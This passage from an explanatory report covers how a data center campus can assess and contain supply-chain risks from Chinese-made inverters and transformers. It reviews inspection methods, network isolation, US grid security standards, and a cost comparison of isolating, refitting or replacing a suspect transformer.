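In a teardown, engineers open the equipment, check every circuit board against the drawings and may X-ray chips they can't identify. This is the most reliable way to find an added radio. But it can ruin the equipment, so the owner of 50 inverters might take apart one or two and assume the others are the same. With a transformer, engineers can search the cabinets quickly, but they would have to drain thousands of gallons of oil to search the tank. They can instead trace every wire that passes through the tank wall, since the steel would block the signal from a radio inside.

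Firmware analysts extract the program from a device and look for fixed passwords, internet addresses and undocumented commands. A quicker check compares a digital fingerprint of the installed firmware with the one the manufacturer published. If the two match, nobody has altered the firmware since its release, so this check can detect tampering during shipment but not malicious code that the manufacturer included.

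Once someone has published a flaw, owners can search lists of hardware and software parts to find every machine with the affected part. The Chinese government may learn of a flaw before it is published. Culler and colleagues describe a 2021 Chinese regulation that gives vendors two days to report a flaw to the industry ministry and restricts who abroad can receive the details.

For a radio survey, technicians place antennas around the running equipment and record its transmissions. A cellular modem usually contacts its network from time to time, so several weeks of recording are more likely to detect one than a single afternoon. Technicians still have to rule out phones and other legitimate radios nearby, and they will miss a radio that doesn't transmit during the survey.

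### Cutting off outside access

An owner who finds an unneeded modem should remove it and its antenna rather than just disable it in software. Removal closes only that communication route, and the manufacturer may void the warranty as a result.

A separate control network keeps power equipment away from office computers, the servers and the internet. This separation matters most for equipment that uses older communication protocols. According to Culler and colleagues, some transformer monitors use versions of DNP3 and Modbus without encryption, and weak authentication may let an intruder on the network send false readings or commands. Field assessments they cite found grid equipment directly exposed to the internet and passwords stored as plain text. Even when a network is well separated, technicians plug laptops into it and bring in updates on USB drives.

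A one-way data link can carry readings out of that network. It is typically an optical fiber with a light source at the equipment end and only a detector at the other, so no command can travel back. The owner still has to decide which readings leave and who receives them. The link also blocks remote repairs and updates, so someone has to do them on site. It suits a transformer monitor well, but a battery that takes instructions from the grid operator needs a channel for incoming commands, which the owner has to filter.

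Local control means staff can run the equipment on site without the manufacturer's server or the internet. The owner can test this by disconnecting the equipment from both for a week while the campus still has other power. If an inverter shuts down because it can't reach its server, it has a weakness like the one behind the Deye lockout, and the test has revealed it when a shutdown does no harm. Staff also need offline copies of all settings and, ideally, spare controllers.

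Buying from several suppliers limits the damage from a shared flaw. Suppose that each controller model has a 1% chance per year of a flaw that lets someone shut down every unit of that model. With one model, the campus has a 1% chance of losing everything. With two independent models, each running half the equipment, the chance of losing at least half is

1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%

but the chance of losing everything is only 0.01%. The average loss is the same, so the owner is paying to avoid the worst case. Two brands may not be independent, though. Culler and colleagues report that most power converters approved for use in California contain at least one component made in China, and competing brands sometimes sell the same product under different names.

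| Measure | Remote sabotage | Data collection | Loss of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory and site tests | Little help | Little help | Catch defects early |
| Teardown | Finds added parts | Finds added parts | No help |
| Firmware analysis | Finds some hidden functions | Finds some hidden functions | No help |
| Parts lists | Speed up the response to known flaws | Speed up the response to known flaws | Show which parts to stock |
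| Radio survey | Finds active radios | Finds active radios | No help |
| Modem removal | Closes one route | Closes one route | No help |
| Separate control network | Blocks many intruders | Blocks many intruders | No help |
| One-way data link | Blocks incoming commands | Little help | No help |
| Local control | Shortens an outage | No help | Keeps equipment running without the manufacturer's service |
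| Several suppliers | Limits the damage from one flaw | Limits what one manufacturer sees | Provides another source |
| Spare transformer | Shortens an outage | No help | Covers the wait for a new one |

### The Energy Department's advice

In its January 2026 analysis of Chinese inverters, the department advised owners to check which communication functions each inverter actually has and disable those they don't need, according to pv magazine's summary. It also advised them to sort components made in "foreign entities of concern", a legal category that includes China, into tiers based on foreign ownership, control and influence over both the manufacturer and the integrator. It further recommended detailed firmware analysis and the use of US-based companies for operation and maintenance.

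The tiers let an owner focus on the most worrying equipment. Suppose a campus has two batteries with inverters made in China. A Chinese company built and integrated the first. The second uses inverters from a German company's Chinese factory, and an American company integrated it. An owner following the advice would probably put the first battery in a stricter tier and might analyze its firmware before every update.

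Hiring an American maintenance firm changes who holds the passwords, but its technicians may still install the manufacturer's firmware. A "US-based" firm could also be the American subsidiary of a Chinese manufacturer, so an owner should check its parent company.

The department noted that manufacturers may keep access for warranty or safety purposes, and that contracts often allow it "as required". An owner reviewing a contract could replace that phrase with specific limits, such as read-only access, or a connection that staff open on request and close after the repair.

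None of the measures pv magazine lists would provide a replacement inverter if China stopped exports.

### The mandatory rules for grid control systems

American utilities must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which NERC writes and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves. The standards cover computers and controllers that the bulk electric system relies on, and sort them into high, medium and low impact according to the harm their failure or misuse could do.

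CIP-013 is the main standard on supply chains. It requires a written plan for managing the cybersecurity risks of buying high- and medium-impact systems, including a process to "identify and assess" risks from vendors, according to *Supply Chain Risk Management*, a presentation by Texas RE, the regional body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas. The plan must cover even a router from an office supply store, as ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Supply Chain Cyber Security Requirement in Depth Part 3* (2019) explains, but only if the purchase began after the standard took effect on October 1, 2020. A relay ordered in 2018 could therefore still be in service without having been covered by such a plan.

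FERC (2025) summarizes two related standards that apply after the purchase. CIP-005 requires a utility to be able to detect and cut a vendor's remote connection, and CIP-010 requires it to prevent and detect unauthorized changes. None of these standards bans equipment from a particular country or requires a teardown.

FERC found gaps in the purchasing rules. A utility can assess a supplier when it signs a contract, then install the equipment years later without reassessing the supplier, which may have a new owner by then. FERC had proposed limiting the time between assessment and installation and requiring periodic reassessment of suppliers. In September 2025 it largely adopted its proposals and gave NERC until March 2027 to submit stronger standards. But it dropped a proposal to make utilities validate the information that vendors give them, so a utility may rely on a vendor's parts list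 without checking it.

Most grid control systems are low impact, according to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), and CIP-013 doesn't cover them. Since April 1, 2026, a separate standard, CIP-003-9, has required their owners to manage vendors' remote access (Morgan Lewis, *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems*, 2023). In March 2026, FERC approved a stronger version, CIP-003-11, which adds checks on all remote users and detection of malicious traffic. When one commenter objected that detecting an intruder achieves little without a duty to respond, FERC replied that these owners must already have an incident response plan.

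### Whether a private campus falls under them

CIP-013 usually won't apply to a campus that owns its substation. The standard covers only certain types of registered company, such as transmission owners and generator owners, and Texas RE's list of these types doesn't include data centers. However, NERC could register a campus as a transmission owner if its switchgear carries power between other parts of the network.

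Even then, much of the substation might be exempt. NERC's general definition of the bulk electric system includes a transformer only if at least two of its windings operate at 100 kV or more, so it leaves out one that lowers 345 kV to 34.5 kV. The 345 kV breakers and their relays could still be covered, but probably as low impact. For a 345 kV substation to be medium impact under the usual test, it must connect to at least three other substations and score more than 3,000 points, with 1,300 points for each line. A campus with two lines has

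2 × 1,300 = 2,600

and fails both parts of the test. A planner can still designate a substation as critical for other reasons.

A power plant generally becomes medium impact at 1,500 MW, more than four times the size of the Abilene plant. A plant on the customer's side of the meter can fall outside the system if it sends at most 75 MVA to the grid and meets certain conditions on backup power. NERC's *CIP-013-3* (2024), a draft of the next version, keeps the exemption for companies with no high- or medium-impact systems.

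If a utility owns the substation, it must comply with CIP-013, but only for its high- and medium-impact systems. Other requirements may apply to campus batteries and solar plants. Steptoe's *NERC proposes which reliability standards will initially be applicable to non-BES IBRs* describes standards that NERC wanted to apply from May 15, 2026, to inverter-based plants of at least 20 MVA connected at 60 kV or higher. These plants are outside the bulk electric system, whose controls CIP-013 is meant to protect.

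### The 2026 rules for computing loads

On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for data centers and other computing loads by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). Six days later, about 3,800 MW of data center load dropped off after a fault on the grid of Dominion, a Virginia utility (Meier, *NERC Computational Load Update*, 2026). That was more than twice the loss in Virginia in 2024.

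NERC proposed two new types of registered company, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator. The rules would apply to sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or higher, and they passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

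The August drafts that Meier summarizes contain no supply-chain rules. They would require owners to share data with grid planners, follow grid operators' instructions, coordinate protection settings and install fault recorders. In April, the drafting team had listed critical infrastructure protection among the remaining gaps, under the heading "Phase 2 & Beyond?", according to *Project 2026-02 Computational Loads*, slides by the team's chair, Taylor (2026). NERC's large-load group has since referred the security work to another group. FERC expects a plan for the next phase by March 1, 2027.

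The first phase could still help against sabotage. Owners would have to give planners the settings that determine when a site disconnects, document that these match the installed equipment, and update the data at least every 13 months. Staff who read the settings directly from the UPS units, rather than copying last year's file, might notice that someone had changed the number of voltage dips that triggers a disconnection.

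### Keep, refit or replace

Suppose a 250 MW campus depends on one 300 MVA transformer made in China. Its protective relays are Western, but its tap-changer controller and monitors come from the Chinese manufacturer. Nobody has found anything wrong with the transformer.

The owner isolates the electronics by unplugging the controller and monitors from every network and removing any modem. The controller can keep adjusting the voltage on its own, or staff can lock the tap changer in one position if the voltage is steady enough. Staff read the gauges and take oil samples in person. An independent thermometer and pressure relay, wired directly to the breaker's trip circuit, can disconnect the transformer even if the Chinese monitor reports a normal temperature. A timer in the controller could still operate the tap changer unless staff have disconnected the controller from the tap changer's motor.

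The owner can refit a transformer's controls by replacing the controller and monitors with another manufacturer's and keeping the tank, core and windings. This removes the suspect electronics, but the new ones may have flaws too. The owner may still need the Chinese manufacturer for some mechanical parts.

**Replacing the transformer** requires the owner to order a new one and keep the old one running until it arrives. Culler and colleagues put the price of a custom unit at $2 million to $10 million. The new transformer will also have electronics that need protection.

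At Abilene's estimated capital cost per megawatt, spread over five years, an idle 250 MW campus wastes about $1.3 billion a year, or $3.6 million a day. Suppose that someone wrecking the transformer would idle the campus for a year while the owner found a temporary unit. Let the yearly chance of that be 0.5% with the electronics connected, 0.1% with them isolated and 0.05% after a refit. The expected loss over three years with the electronics connected is

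3 × 0.005 × $1.3 billion ≈ $19.5 million

The comparison below assumes that the owner isolates the electronics while waiting for a refit but does nothing while waiting for a replacement.

| | Isolate | Refit | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and labor | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | $8 million |
| Wait | Two weeks | Six months | Three years |
| Computing lost during the work | None | $3.6 million (one day) | $18 million (five days) |
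| Expected sabotage loss over three years | $3.9 million | $2.3 million | $19.5 million |
| Total over three years | $4 million | $6.4 million | About $45 million |

Isolation is the cheapest choice for the first three years. A refit saves another $0.65 million a year once it is finished, so if the owner does the work during a planned outage, the savings cover the extra $0.4 million in under a year. An owner who has ordered a replacement should also isolate the old transformer, which would lower that total to about $30 million.

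The probabilities are invented, and the choice between isolation and a refit depends on them. If the chance of sabotage were more than about 2.5 times as high in every case, a refit would be cheaper than isolation over the three years. If it were ten times as high, isolation would cost about $39 million, a refit about $27 million, and waiting for a replacement with the electronics connected about $221 million. A forced removal under the 2026 order might require switching the transformer off immediately, which would waste $3.9 billion of computing over three years unless the campus had other power.

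A second transformer is still worth buying, mainly because transformers can break down without sabotage. If the chance of a breakdown is 1% a year, the expected loss is $13 million a year, more than the price of a new unit. Even if the foundation and switchgear doubled that cost, the new transformer would pay for itself in little more than a year after delivery. The owner should then keep the Chinese transformer as a spare instead of scrapping it.

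### Function and origin

The example supports the industry's argument, which Trabish reported in November, for restricting equipment by function and capability instead of country of origin. The owner keeps the same transformer and removes most of the assumed risk of sabotage by changing what it is connected to.

The reply is that no test can prove a device harmless. Suppose that a controller's firmware contains a hidden command that works only when it receives one particular 64-bit number. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ such numbers. Testers trying a million a second would need, on average,

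(2⁶⁴ / 2) / 1,000,000 ≈ 9.2 × 10¹² seconds

or about 290,000 years, to find the right one. An analyst who reads the code might spot the command much sooner, but a good saboteur would disguise it as an ordinary programming error. A buyer who can't rule this out has a reason to prefer a manufacturer that a hostile government can't command.

That reason is strongest for equipment that has to stay connected, such as the controls of a battery that responds to the grid. It is weak for a transformer whose owner has removed the original electronics. Culler and colleagues say "backdoor electronics" were discovered in Chinese transformers, but they cite only a 2021 journal article and describe no device. The attacks they list on transformer monitors are theoretical.

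Testing also doesn't protect against a supply cutoff, because even if a transformer passes every inspection, its manufacturer may be unable to ship the next one. SAFE, the energy-security group, wants the government to pair any restrictions with Defense Production Act funding for domestic production. Its priorities are transformers, communications and grid control equipment, and materials and components for grid batteries. New factories would take years to build, so a campus that needs a spare sooner has to order it from an existing manufacturer.
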